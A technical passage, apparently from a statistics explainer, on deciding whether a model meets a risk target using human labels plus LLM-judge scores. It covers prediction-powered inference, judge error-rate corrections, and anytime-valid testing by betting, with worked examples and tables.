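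bias = −Cov(ℓ, f) · (1 − 2E[f]) / (n · Var(f)).

For the 90% judge, this bias is −0.003 with 100 labels and −0.016 with 20. The bias is negative, which favors passing the model, whenever the correlation is positive and the judge flags fewer than half of the answers. The judge usually flags fewer than half when the model has a serious chance of passing.

The error bars also come out too short. The usual standard error treats the estimated weight as if the team had known it beforehand. With a very large judge-only sample, the estimated variance is

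[ V̂ar(ℓ) − Ĉov(ℓ, f)²/Var(f) ] / n,

where the hats mark estimates from the labelled answers. The team subtracts a square, so the result can never exceed the human-only estimate, V̂ar(ℓ)/n. In a small sample, even random scores have some accidental covariance with the human labels. A judge that guesses at random therefore appears to make the estimate more precise while in fact making it less so.

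Cross-fitting avoids the double use. The team splits its human labels into two halves, chooses the weight on one half and estimates the risk on the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This makes the estimate unbiased at every sample size, but each weight now rests on half as many labels, so the judge has to be better before it helps. For Gaussian losses the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2):

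| Human labels | Correlation needed, same labels used twice | Correlation needed, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

These thresholds are too low for a model that rarely fails. Mani and colleagues also derived an exact variance for cross-fitted PPI++ under almost any distribution. By their formula, the 90% judge begins to help at 24 labels when the true risk is 0.10, whereas the Gaussian rule gives 10. If the model fails on only 1% of answers, even a judge that never makes a mistake begins to help only at about 390 labels. The judge's weight is estimated from half of those labels, which contain two failures on average but can easily contain none or four. The estimate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 2, although the best weight for a perfect judge is 1.

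Results on real data were similar. Mani and colleagues drew 50,000 small samples from a protein dataset. Predictions based on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had a correlation of 0.81 with the dataset's true labels. PPI++ needed at least 10 labels to beat the human-only average, and 20 with cross-fitting. The Gaussian rule would have predicted 4 and 8. On a dataset of galaxy images, the corresponding numbers were 6 and 12.

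On the protein data, reusing the labels usually gave a smaller error than cross-fitting, but with 20 labels its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted or human-only intervals. When Mani and colleagues degraded the predictions to a correlation of 0.48, cross-fitting matched the coverage of the human-only intervals, but reusing the labels still fell short. A team that only wants a good estimate of the risk might still choose to reuse the labels. Cross-fitting is safer for a pass decision, because intervals that are too short lead to more false passes.

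Cross-fitting still does not limit false passes to a chosen δ, because a pass decision based on the estimate and its standard error relies on the normal approximation. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their stratified intervals. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues give a version of PPI that holds at any sample size. It uses one finite-sample bound for the average gap and another for the judge's average, and divides the allowed error probability between them. But the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a loss, so a bound that uses only the range is twice as wide for the gap as for the human losses. Park and colleagues also keep the finite-sample guarantee, but they do so by putting the PPI correction inside a betting test and adjusting the reliance weight as evidence about the judge accumulates.

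## Does it help to measure the judge's error rates instead?

PPI corrects a judge's mistakes with a single number, the average gap between the judge's labels and the human labels. An older approach uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags a real failure (TPR) and how often it flags a good answer (FPR). It then uses these two rates to estimate the true risk from the judge's average.

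### Working backwards from the judge's average

For losses of 0 or 1, setting the judge's average equal to FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R and solving for R gives

R̂ = (f̄ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where f̄ is the judge's average on the N answers without human labels. Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, applies it to LLM judges.

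The lenient judge catches 60% of failures and flags 2% of good answers. Its average was 0.107 for a model with a true risk of 0.15, and the formula recovers that risk: (0.107 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 0.15. But the team has to estimate the two rates. If 15 of its 100 human-labelled answers are failures, the judge should catch about 9 of them. If it catches 10, the risk estimate drops to 0.13, and if it catches 8, the estimate rises to 0.17.

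The division by TPR − FPR magnifies such errors. With n₁ failures and n₀ good answers among the human labels, the variance is approximately

Var(R̂) ≈ [ f̄(1 − f̄)/N + R² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − R)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

For the three judges in the toy case, with a true risk of 0.10, 100 human labels and 1,000 judge-only answers, the standard deviations compare as follows:

| Agreement with the human loss | Human labels only | Error-rate correction | Full PPI | PPI at the best weight |
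|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 70% | 0.030 | 0.121 | 0.051 | 0.029 |

PPI does better in every row, and its advantage extends beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues, proves that with large samples and a judge that does better than guessing, full PPI has a lower variance than the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect, in which case the variances are equal.

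The correction is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how often answers fail. Chen and colleagues also study a maximum likelihood estimate that uses the labels in both ways, by fitting the risk, TPR and FPR together. With large samples, it is as precise as PPI++ at its best weight, and no other standard estimate is more precise. Modelling the judge's errors therefore does not in itself reduce precision.

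On real votes, correcting for the judge's error rates gave much wider intervals than PPI++. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and treated a random 10% of the human votes as the labelled sample. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies an error by about seven. Over 1,000 random splits, the correction's 90% intervals for the win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and their coverage was close to the intended 90%.

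### Which answers should humans label?

Lee and colleagues try to reduce the variance by choosing how many failures and how many good answers to label. They start with a small pilot, for example 10 answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. When the judge is fairly accurate, the shortest interval then comes from a ratio of about

n₁/n₀ ≈ [ f̄ / (1 − f̄) ] · √[ (1 − TPR) / FPR ].

Suppose the judge flags 20% of all answers, misses 30% of failures and flags 10% of good answers. The ratio is 0.43, so 200 labels should cover about 60 failures and 140 good answers. By the variance formula, this makes the interval about 11% shorter than an equal split would. A plain random sample would contain about 33 failures and give an interval almost as short.

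The team also doesn't know which answers are failures until humans have labelled them. The true risk in this example is about 0.17, so finding 60 failures means labelling about 360 random answers, unless the team already has a stock of known failures. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged wouldn't work, because the judge would then appear to catch every failure.

In simulations with 200 human labels, the 95% intervals of Lee and colleagues had close to the intended coverage at all 21 levels of accuracy. On Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, coverage was 95–99%. But a team could also spend its labels on a simple human average. For a judge that is right with the same probability q on good and bad answers, and with large samples, the correction has the lower variance only if

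R(1 − R) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

A 90% judge meets this condition when the true risk is between 0.17 and 0.83. Most models with a serious chance of passing a 10% limit have a risk below 0.17. The conference poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* plots several current judges using Chatbot Arena votes. None falls in the region where the correction beats human labels alone, though stronger judges come closer.

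### Moving the limit instead of the estimate

Feng and colleagues use the same two rates to make a pass decision. They leave the judge's average as it is and convert the target risk to the judge's scale:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

If the judge is better than guessing, the true risk is below α exactly when the judge's long-run average is below α′. The team estimates α′ from its human labels and passes the model if

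f̄ < α′ − z · √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ],

where z comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the judge's average, in the estimate of TPR and in the estimate of FPR. Extra judge scores shrink only the term with N.

Suppose the target is 0.10, and humans label 200 answers from a model whose true risk is 0.05. The judge flags 9 of the 10 answers that humans label as failures and 19 of the 190 they label as good. The estimated rates are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, and the converted limit is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. With 10,000 judge scores, the three terms are 0.000015, 0.000090 and 0.000384. The safety margin is 1.645 times the square root of their sum, or 0.036, so the pass mark is 0.18 − 0.036 = 0.144.

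A model with a risk of 0.05 has an average judge loss of about 0.14, just under the cutoff. By the normal approximation, it passes about 57% of the time. The human-only test that Feng and colleagues use as a baseline would allow 13 failures in 200 and pass this model 87% of the time, so the team would have done better without its judge.

### How good must the judge be?

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for their test to have more power than the human-only one. With many judge scores and a large labelled sample, the judge helps if and only if

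(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

With a target of 0.10 and a true risk of 0.05, this gives:

| TPR | FPR | Left side | Right side | Does the judge help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.99 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.62 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.56 | Yes |

The judge that flags 10% of good answers would not help even if it caught every failure. Good answers make up 95% of the total, so uncertainty about how many of them the judge flags obscures the signal from the failures. If the judge catches 90% of failures (a TPR of 0.9), it helps only if it flags fewer than about 2.2% of good answers.

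This demanding standard comes from the method as much as from the judge. At the same true risk, the losses from the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have a squared correlation of 0.25 with the human losses. With enough judge scores, PPI at its best weight could therefore use this judge to remove about a quarter of the variance.

### How firm is the limit on false passes?

The finite-sample claim of Feng and colleagues rests on a theorem that is weaker than the claim:

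Pr(false pass) ≤ δ + O(1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀).

The O( ) stands for a remainder that is at most some constant times the sum in brackets. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so a team can't calculate the bound for its own sample. The remainder can also be large. If the constant were 1, having 10 labelled failures would add 0.32 to a δ of 0.05.

The danger is greatest when the labelled sample contains few failures and the judge happens to flag them all. The estimated TPR is then 1, which raises the converted limit and sets the TPR term in the safety margin to zero. If the judge also flagged no good answers, the FPR term is zero too, and the margin accounts only for random variation in the judge's average.

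Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and never flags a good answer, and a model's risk is just above the target of 0.10. With 50 human labels, there is about a 36% chance that the judge catches every labelled failure. When that happens, the pass mark with 10,000 judge scores is about 0.095. The judge's average score is about 0.08, so the model passes. The false-pass rate is therefore about 36% instead of the intended 5%. With 100 labels, it is still about 15%.

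Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the labelled set is extremely small, such as fewer than 5 answers, and they suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases. The example above shows that 50 labels can also be too few. Lee and colleagues partly avoid the problem by adding one flagged and one unflagged answer to each group before calculating their interval, so the margin is never zero, but the interval is still an approximation.

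### Results on toxic comments and unsafe answers

Feng and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In the first, small Qwen and Llama models classified comments from Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, two datasets of abusive online posts, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. In the second, Alpaca-7B answered prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels, and an unsafe answer counted as a failure. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters served as judges. Each setting had 1,000 trials with an intended false-pass rate of 5%.

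The false-pass rates stayed under control in these experiments and in simulations with 100 human labels and a target of 0.25. In those simulations, a model at the limit produces about 25 labelled failures, enough to avoid the worst of the problem above. The error-rate test had more power than human labels alone when the judge had a high TPR and a low FPR. PPI usually had more power still, especially with poor judges, though some versions of PPI had less power than the error-rate test in simulations with very good judges.

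A hypothetical test that knew the exact TPR and FPR beat every practical method. A team can close part of this gap if it can safely assume a range for each rate, for example that the judge catches at least 80% of failures. Feng and colleagues found that assuming such ranges raised the test's power, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But if the true rate lies outside the assumed range, the rate of false passes can exceed δ.

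Their appendix shows how unstable the estimates can be. Across four samples of 25 human labels, all with the same classifier and judge on the Hate Speech data, the estimated FPR was 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. In the last sample, the judge also caught all 8 failures, so the conversion raised the limit from 0.30 to 0.67. The judge's average of 0.45 was below that limit, so the classifier passed even though its true error rate was 0.41. These samples were picked to show the two tests disagreeing, so they are not typical.

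### What the error rates are good for

The error-rate correction has an advantage when the labelled answers come from a population with a different failure rate from the answers being tested. Suppose a team labelled answers from an old model with a failure rate of 0.10 and now tests a new one with a failure rate of 0.30, using a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on both. The judge's average on the new answers is 0.34. The error-rate correction gives the correct value, (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.30. Full PPI subtracts the old gap of 0.08 and gives 0.26. PPI++ with a weight of 0.44 stays closer to the old human average and gives 0.17. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

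This works only if the judge's error rates carry over from the old answers to the new ones. Fiedler's judge had very different false positive rates for two models in biology, and he advises against sharing error rates across models without a specific justification. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long answers when length affects the judge, but each group then needs its own human labels.

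The error rates also help diagnose the judge's mistakes. TPR and FPR show whether the judge misses failures or flags too many good answers, whereas PPI's average gap can be zero for a judge that makes many mistakes of both kinds, because they cancel out. On Jigsaw, Feng and colleagues compared three judge set-ups, and their test had the most power with one that combined two prompts and flagged an answer only if it was flagged under both. A team that compares prompts this way needs either separate human labels for the final test or a correction for having chosen the best set-up.

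A team can keep using PPI and calculate both rates from the human labels it already has. Fiedler recommends reporting them with confidence intervals, along with TPR − FPR. With few labelled failures, the interval for TPR will be wide. For example, a judge that catches 9 out of 10 failures could have an actual TPR anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

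## How does testing by betting give a guarantee at any sample size?

Most of the corrections described so far use a normal approximation to decide how far below the target an estimate must fall for the model to pass. Testing by betting doesn't need one. The evaluator bets imaginary money that the model's losses will be lower than the target allows, and a large profit is evidence that the model meets the target. In the basic game, every loss comes from a human label, though judge-corrected scores can later replace these losses.

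### The rules of the game

The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing each label, the evaluator chooses a bet λ of zero or more. Once the label arrives and gives a loss ℓ, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ(ℓ − α). After n labels the wealth is

Wₙ = Πᵢ (1 − λᵢ(ℓᵢ − α)).

A loss below the target α raises the wealth and a loss above it lowers the wealth. The model passes when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

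Suppose the target risk is 0.10, the allowed false-pass probability is 0.10 and the evaluator always bets 0.5. The wealth must then reach 10. A good answer (loss 0) multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a failure (loss 1) multiplies it by 0.55. If the model's risk is exactly 0.10, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. If the risk is 0.12, the average multiplier is 0.99, so the evaluator loses an average of 1% of its wealth per label.

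A model with no failures passes after 48 labels, because 1.05⁴⁷ is about 9.9 and 1.05⁴⁸ is about 10.4. Each failure cancels the gains from about 12 good answers, so a model needs 61 labels with one failure, 74 with two, and 87 with three.

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) develop this game into practical tests and confidence intervals. They also prove that any wealth process that starts at 1, never goes negative and is fair for every loss distribution with an average of α must follow this formula for some choice of bets.

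The wealth also measures the strength of the evidence when the model does not pass. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, while a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Shafer argues that people understand this multiple better than a p-value because everyone knows that a gambler can win by luck.

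### Why a bad model rarely passes

Suppose the model should fail, so R > α. When the next label arrives, the bet is already fixed, and the expected multiplier is

E[1 − λᵢ(ℓᵢ − α) | earlier labels] = 1 − λᵢ(R − α) ≤ 1.

When the model should fail, the expected wealth after the next label is at most the current wealth. Since the starting wealth is 1, E[Wₙ] ≤ 1 after n labels. The wealth is therefore an e-value, which is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the model should fail.

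Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on false passes. Let p be the probability that a bad model's wealth is at least 1/δ after n labels. Those cases contribute at least p/δ to the expected wealth, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So p/δ ≤ E[Wₙ] ≤ 1, and therefore p ≤ δ. In the example, if a bad model ended with a wealth of at least 10 more than a tenth of the time, its expected wealth would be above 1, which would violate the bound E[Wₙ] ≤ 1.

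Markov's inequality covers a single look at the wealth after a fixed number of labels. Ville's inequality covers every look:

Pr(Wₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

Suppose the evaluator bets zero once the wealth reaches 1/δ. The rules allow this because the decision depends only on labels already seen. The wealth then stays constant, so it is at least 1/δ after n labels exactly when it has reached 1/δ by then. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most δ. This is true for every n, so the bound holds however long the evaluator continues, which makes the test anytime-valid.

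The proof needs three conditions. The losses must lie within known limits, here 0 and 1. The evaluator must fix each bet before seeing the next label. The next answer must also have an expected loss of R whatever the earlier labels were, which is true when the answers are drawn independently at random from the population. Under these conditions, the proof holds for any sample size n and any shape of loss distribution.

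It is easy to break the rule that each bet must be placed before its label is seen. An evaluator who saw the label first could bet 0.5 on every good answer and nothing on every failure. The wealth would never fall, and any model that sometimes answers correctly would eventually pass. Sorting the labels before betting would have a similar effect.

A team that only wants to know a model's accuracy on the benchmark itself draws questions from a fixed list without repeats, so each label slightly changes the expected loss on the remaining questions. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the betting game to this case.

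### How large should the bets be?

Any sequence of bets that follows the rules keeps the limit on false passes. The size of the bets affects only how often and how soon a good model passes.

Markov's inequality applies only if the wealth can never become negative. A loss of 1 gives the smallest multiplier, 1 − λ(1 − α), so the bet λ can be at most 1/(1 − α), or about 1.11 in the example. An evaluator who always bets this maximum passes a model after 22 good answers in a row, but a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero. An exact binomial test also requires 22 good answers to pass a model with no failures. Shafer describes every standard test as an all-or-nothing bet of this kind, which pays 1/δ if the data fall in a chosen region and nothing otherwise.

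For a model with a true risk of 0.05, the expected wealth grows fastest at the maximum bet. Yet after 100 labels, the evaluator who makes that bet has lost everything with a probability of 99.4%. The high average comes from rare runs without any failure. A better aim is to maximize the expected logarithm of the wealth, a principle that Shafer traces to John Kelly's work on gambling in 1956. The wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers a long sum stays close to n times its average term. That average is the growth rate:

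g(λ) = E[log(1 − λ(ℓ − α))],

where log is the natural logarithm. For losses of 0 or 1 it becomes

g(λ) = (1 − R) · log(1 + λα) + R · log(1 − λ(1 − α)).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best constant bet, λ* = (α − R) / (α(1 − α)). This is 0.56 for a model with a risk of 0.05 and 0.22 for a model with a risk of 0.08. Betting too much can be worse than betting too little. With a bet of 0.5, the growth rate is positive only if the risk is below about 0.075, so the evaluator would usually lose money on a model with a risk of 0.08, even though that model should pass.

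The evaluator doesn't know R, so the bets have to adapt to the labels. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a rule that, for this one-sided test, takes the form

λᵢ = min{ c/(1 − α), √[ 2 log(1/δ) / (n · σ̂²ᵢ₋₁) ] }.

Here n is the planned number of labels, and σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ is the variance estimated from the labels already seen, with a starting guess of 1/4. The constant c, usually 1/2 or 3/4, keeps the bet below the maximum.

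Voráček and Orabona (2025) explain in *STaR-Bets* where the square root comes from. Let S be the sum of the differences α − ℓᵢ and V the sum of their squares. For small constant bets, the logarithm of the wealth is roughly λS − λ²V/2. The best λ in hindsight is S/V, which gives a log wealth of λ²V/2. Setting this equal to log(1/δ), replacing V with n times the variance, and solving for λ gives the rule. The rule therefore picks the bet that would be best if the evidence were only just sufficient after n labels.

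With 300 planned labels, the rule starts with a bet of 0.25. For a model with a risk of 0.05, the bet then rises to about 0.57, almost exactly the best constant bet. With 100 planned labels, the square root rises to about 0.98, so the bet is capped at 0.83 (for c = 3/4). A poor choice of n can slow the test down, but it can't raise the false-pass rate above δ.

Cover's universal portfolio, a method from investment theory, doesn't require the evaluator to plan the sample size in advance. The evaluator divides the starting wealth among many constant bets, from zero to the maximum, and lets each share grow or shrink. The total wealth is the average over these bets. The bets that do well come to hold most of the money, so the overall bet moves towards the best one.

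Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, prove that this strategy reaches the best possible growth rate in the long run. Its log wealth falls short of that of the best constant bet, chosen in hindsight, by at most

½ log(n + 1) + log 2.

With 100 labels, the wealth could therefore be as little as one twentieth of what the best bet would have earned, which is a large reduction when the wealth only has to reach 10. But this is the worst case, and the bound grows much more slowly than the log wealth of a good bet. It therefore matters less for smaller values of δ, which take more labels.

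Park and colleagues use the universal portfolio for most of their experiments because it meets the conditions of their efficiency theorem. They report that the rule from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also performs very well and takes far less computing. The standard form of another common rule, the Online Newton Step, caps bets at 0.5, which can increase the number of labels needed when the model is excellent. At a risk of 0.02, the best bet is 0.89 and needs about 45 labels, while a constant bet of 0.5 needs about 64.

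### How many labels does a pass take?

The log wealth must rise from 0 to log(1/δ) and gains g per label on average, so the test needs about log(1/δ)/g labels. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that no betting strategy in this game has a lower expected number of labels than log(1/δ) divided by the best growth rate. As δ approaches zero, the ratio of the universal portfolio's expected number of labels to this lower bound approaches 1.

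A rough formula shows how the number depends on the model. For small y, log(1 − y) is close to −y − y²/2. Substituting y = λ(ℓ − α) and taking the average gives

g(λ) ≈ λ(α − R) − (λ²/2) · [ Var(ℓ) + (α − R)² ],

because the average of (ℓ − α)² is Var(ℓ) + (α − R)². The right-hand side is largest at λ = (α − R) / [ Var(ℓ) + (α − R)² ], where it equals

(α − R)² / ( 2[ Var(ℓ) + (α − R)² ] ).

Dividing log(1/δ) by this growth rate gives

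labels needed ≈ 2 · [ 1 + Var(ℓ)/(α − R)² ] · log(1/δ).

The distance between the risk and the target matters most, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed if the variance stays the same. An accurate judge could reduce the number of labels needed by lowering the variance, since halving the variance nearly halves that number when the variance term dominates. Making δ ten times smaller, from 0.10 to 0.01, only doubles the number of labels, because log(100) is twice log(10).

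For losses of 0 or 1, the exact growth rate is easy to calculate, so the approximation can be checked. With a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the results are:

| True risk | Best constant bet | Growth rate per label | Labels needed, exact growth rate | Labels needed, rough formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.0513 | 45 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.0167 | 138 | 92 |
| 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.0055 | 417 | 338 |
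| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.0024 | 972 | 852 |

The rough formula gives too few labels in every row, and far too few for the best models. At a risk of 0.02 it gives 19, but even a model that never fails needs 22. The formula falls short because a failure moves y far from zero, where the approximation understates how much the bet loses. At a risk of 0.05 the formula implies a bet of 1.0, at which the true growth rate is negative. A team planning its labelling budget should calculate g directly and use the formula only to see how the number of labels scales.

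### Other tests with the same number of labels

Hoeffding's inequality gives another guarantee for any bounded loss. The model passes if

R̂ + √[ log(1/δ) / (2n) ] ≤ α,

where R̂ is the average human loss. With 100 labels and δ = 0.10, the margin under the root comes to 0.107, which is larger than the whole target of 0.10. No model could pass, even with a perfect record, until it had answered 116 questions.

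Voráček and Orabona show that Hoeffding's test is a betting test with the multiplier exp(λ(α − ℓ) − λ²/8). The term λ²/8 allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. A loss with an average of 0.10 has a variance of at most 0.09, so the evaluator bets at worse odds than necessary.

For losses of 0 or 1, the exact binomial test (the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval) is the natural alternative to a betting test. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) finds the Clopper-Pearson bound much tighter than Hoeffding's when the probability is near 0 or 1. The table compares the tests with at most 100 labels, a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.10. The betting tests stop as soon as the wealth reaches 10, and the other two are run once, after the hundredth label.

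| Test | Earliest possible pass | Chance of passing a model with risk 0.05 | Chance of passing a model with risk 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | never | 0% | 0% |
| Constant bet of 0.50 | 48 labels | 40% | 3% |
| Constant bet of 0.67 | 36 labels | 55% | 7% |
| Constant bet of 0.83 | 29 labels | 51% | 9% |
| Exact binomial | 100 labels | 62% | 6% |

The exact test has the most power here. A betting test with a well-chosen bet has nearly as much and can finish much earlier, but choosing a good bet requires some knowledge of the model.

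Betting loses some power because Markov's inequality is exact only if the game for a model at the limit always ends with a wealth of 0 or 1/δ. Many games end somewhere in between, at 2 or 0.3, and that leftover wealth counts towards the average of 1 without producing a pass. Voráček and Orabona reduce this loss by recalculating the bet after each label from the number of labels left and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow. An evaluator who is behind near the end makes large bets, and one who has reached the goal stops betting. In their simulations on yes-or-no data, the recalculated bets gave intervals nearly as narrow as those of the best binomial methods, while an ordinary betting method gave clearly wider ones.

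Betting has a clearer advantage when losses can take values between 0 and 1, as they do when experts give partial credit. The binomial test doesn't apply to such losses. Suppose half of a model's answers have a loss of 0 and the other half 0.1, so its risk is 0.05. A constant bet of 0.83 gains 8.3% on each perfect answer and breaks even on the others, so the model passes after about 58 labels. With an average loss of 0.05, Hoeffding's test would need about 460 labels to pass the model, because the test's margin doesn't shrink when losses vary little.

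A recent result weakens this advantage for a team that looks at its data only once. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) studies a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 and Vlassis and Thomas proved valid in 2026. To run the test, the team adds one imaginary answer with the worst loss, 1, to its n real ones. It then draws random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely, and calculates the weighted average loss. The p-value is the probability that this average is at least α, and the model passes if the p-value is at most δ.

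For losses of 0 or 1, this gives the same result as the exact binomial test. For any losses, the p-value is at most 1 divided by the final wealth of the best constant bet, even if the team chooses that bet after seeing the losses. The resulting interval was the shortest in all of Ming and colleagues' simulations. Their comparison assumes that the losses are independent and the number of labels is fixed in advance. So a team that has finished collecting human labels and has one decision to make would usually do better with the binomial test or Gaffke's test than with a constant bet.

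### What goes wrong when a team keeps checking

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well models read financial charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop runs early because of budget limits, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model. A test designed to be run once on a fixed number of labels can then lose its guarantee.

Suppose a team applies the exact binomial test after every label, up to 100, and passes the model at the first significant result. With a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the model passes after 22 labels with no failures, 38 with one, 52 with two, 65 with three, 78 with four or 91 with five. Any one of these checks alone would have a false-pass probability below 10%. But because the team checks repeatedly, a model with a risk just above 0.10 passes about 23% of the time. If the team never stopped collecting labels, a model with a risk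 of exactly 0.10 would eventually pass with certainty.

The betting tests in the table already allow for a check after every label. The team can also decide to continue after seeing the result. If the wealth is 6 when the planned 100 labels run out, the team can buy more labels and keep multiplying from 6. With a fixed-size test, buying more labels after a near miss would give the model a second chance that the test did not account for.

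But a team can't abandon a losing game and start a new one with a wealth of 1. If each game has a 10% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in two independent games is 19%. The team must carry the low wealth forward or divide δ between the games in advance.

The order of the labels matters too, because the wealth might reach 10 in one order and not in another. Shuffling the labels until the model passes would break the guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the final wealth over many random orders instead. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so Markov's inequality applies, but only for a single look at a fixed n.

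### Turning the bets into a confidence interval

A team may want to know how low the risk could reasonably be said to be, as well as whether it is below 0.10. It can find out by playing the same game against many possible targets at once. For each candidate target a between 0 and 1, the team uses the same labels and the same bet and calculates

Wₙ(a) = Πᵢ (1 − λ(ℓᵢ − a)).

With the bet held fixed, the wealth rises as a rises. The smallest candidate at which the wealth reaches 1/δ, called U, is an upper confidence bound on the risk. If the true risk R is above U, the wealth in the game against a = R is also at least 1/δ. That game is fair, so this happens with probability at most δ.

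Suppose 3 of 100 answers are failures, the bet is 0.5 and δ is 0.10. The wealth reaches 10 at a = 0.087, so the team can report with 90% confidence that the risk is at most 8.7%. The exact binomial bound for the same data is 6.6%, and Hoeffding's is 13.7%.

The team can update the betting bound after every label. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the bound ever falls below the true risk is at most δ, so the team can keep the lowest bound so far. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a benchmark, so that an evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

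To get an interval with both a lower and an upper end, the team plays a second set of games in which it bets that the losses will be higher than each candidate. Park and colleagues give each side half of δ. They also cap the bet at 1 for human losses instead of 1/(1 − α), which ensures the wealth always rises with the candidate target.

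## How can judge scores enter the bet without a weak judge wasting labels?

A betting test works with any observations that lie within known limits and average out to the true risk R. Human losses and PPI's corrected losses both meet these conditions. If the judge is good, the corrected losses vary less than the human ones, so the wealth reaches 1/δ with fewer human labels. But a poor judge makes them vary more, and the team then needs more human labels than it would have without a judge.

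### Betting on corrected losses

Einbinder and colleagues built a test of this kind, which Park and colleagues call R-AutoEval. The team splits its N judge-only answers into n equal blocks and gives each human label a block of its own, with r = N/n answers in it. If f̄′ᵢ is the judge's average loss on block i, the observation for label i is

qᵢ = f̄′ᵢ + ℓᵢ − fᵢ.

The team then bets on qᵢ as it would on a human loss. Suppose the target is 0.12, the bet is 0.5 and each block has ten answers. The judge flags two of the ten. It also flags the labelled answer, which the human marks as good. The observation is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, and the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1.46. The wealth grows because the judge's mistake on the labelled answer makes its other flags weaker evidence of bad answers.

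The limit on false passes holds for any judge, however bad, as long as the team finalizes the judge before looking at the human labels. As in PPI, the judge's average cancels out, so the average of qᵢ is R. A bad model's expected multiplier is therefore still at most 1.

The separate blocks matter here because, if the team put the same overall judge average into every observation, a chance error in that average would skew every bet in the same direction. With separate blocks, each observation is a fresh draw. The blocks don't reduce precision, since the average of the n observations is the ordinary PPI estimate from all N judge scores. The team also doesn't have to divide δ between a bound for the judge's average and a bound for the gap, as in the earlier finite-sample version of PPI.

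Using judge scores widens the range of possible observations. The judge's average on a block lies between 0 and 1 and the gap lies between −1 and 1, so an observation can be anywhere from −1 to 2. The cap on the bet therefore falls from 1/(1 − α) to 1/(2 − α), or from 1.14 to 0.53 with a target of 0.12. An observation of 2 would require the judge to miss a failure and also flag every answer in the block. The chance of that is below one in a billion for a judge that is right 90% of the time, with ten answers per block and a true risk of 0.10, but the cap has to allow for it for the guarantee to hold.

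Because of the cap, even a perfect judge can increase the number of labels needed. If the target is 0.10, δ = 0.10, the model never fails and the judge never errs, then every observation is 0. With the largest bet on human losses, the model passes after 22 labels, as before. With the largest bet on corrected losses, each label multiplies the wealth by only about 1.05, so the model needs 45 labels to pass.

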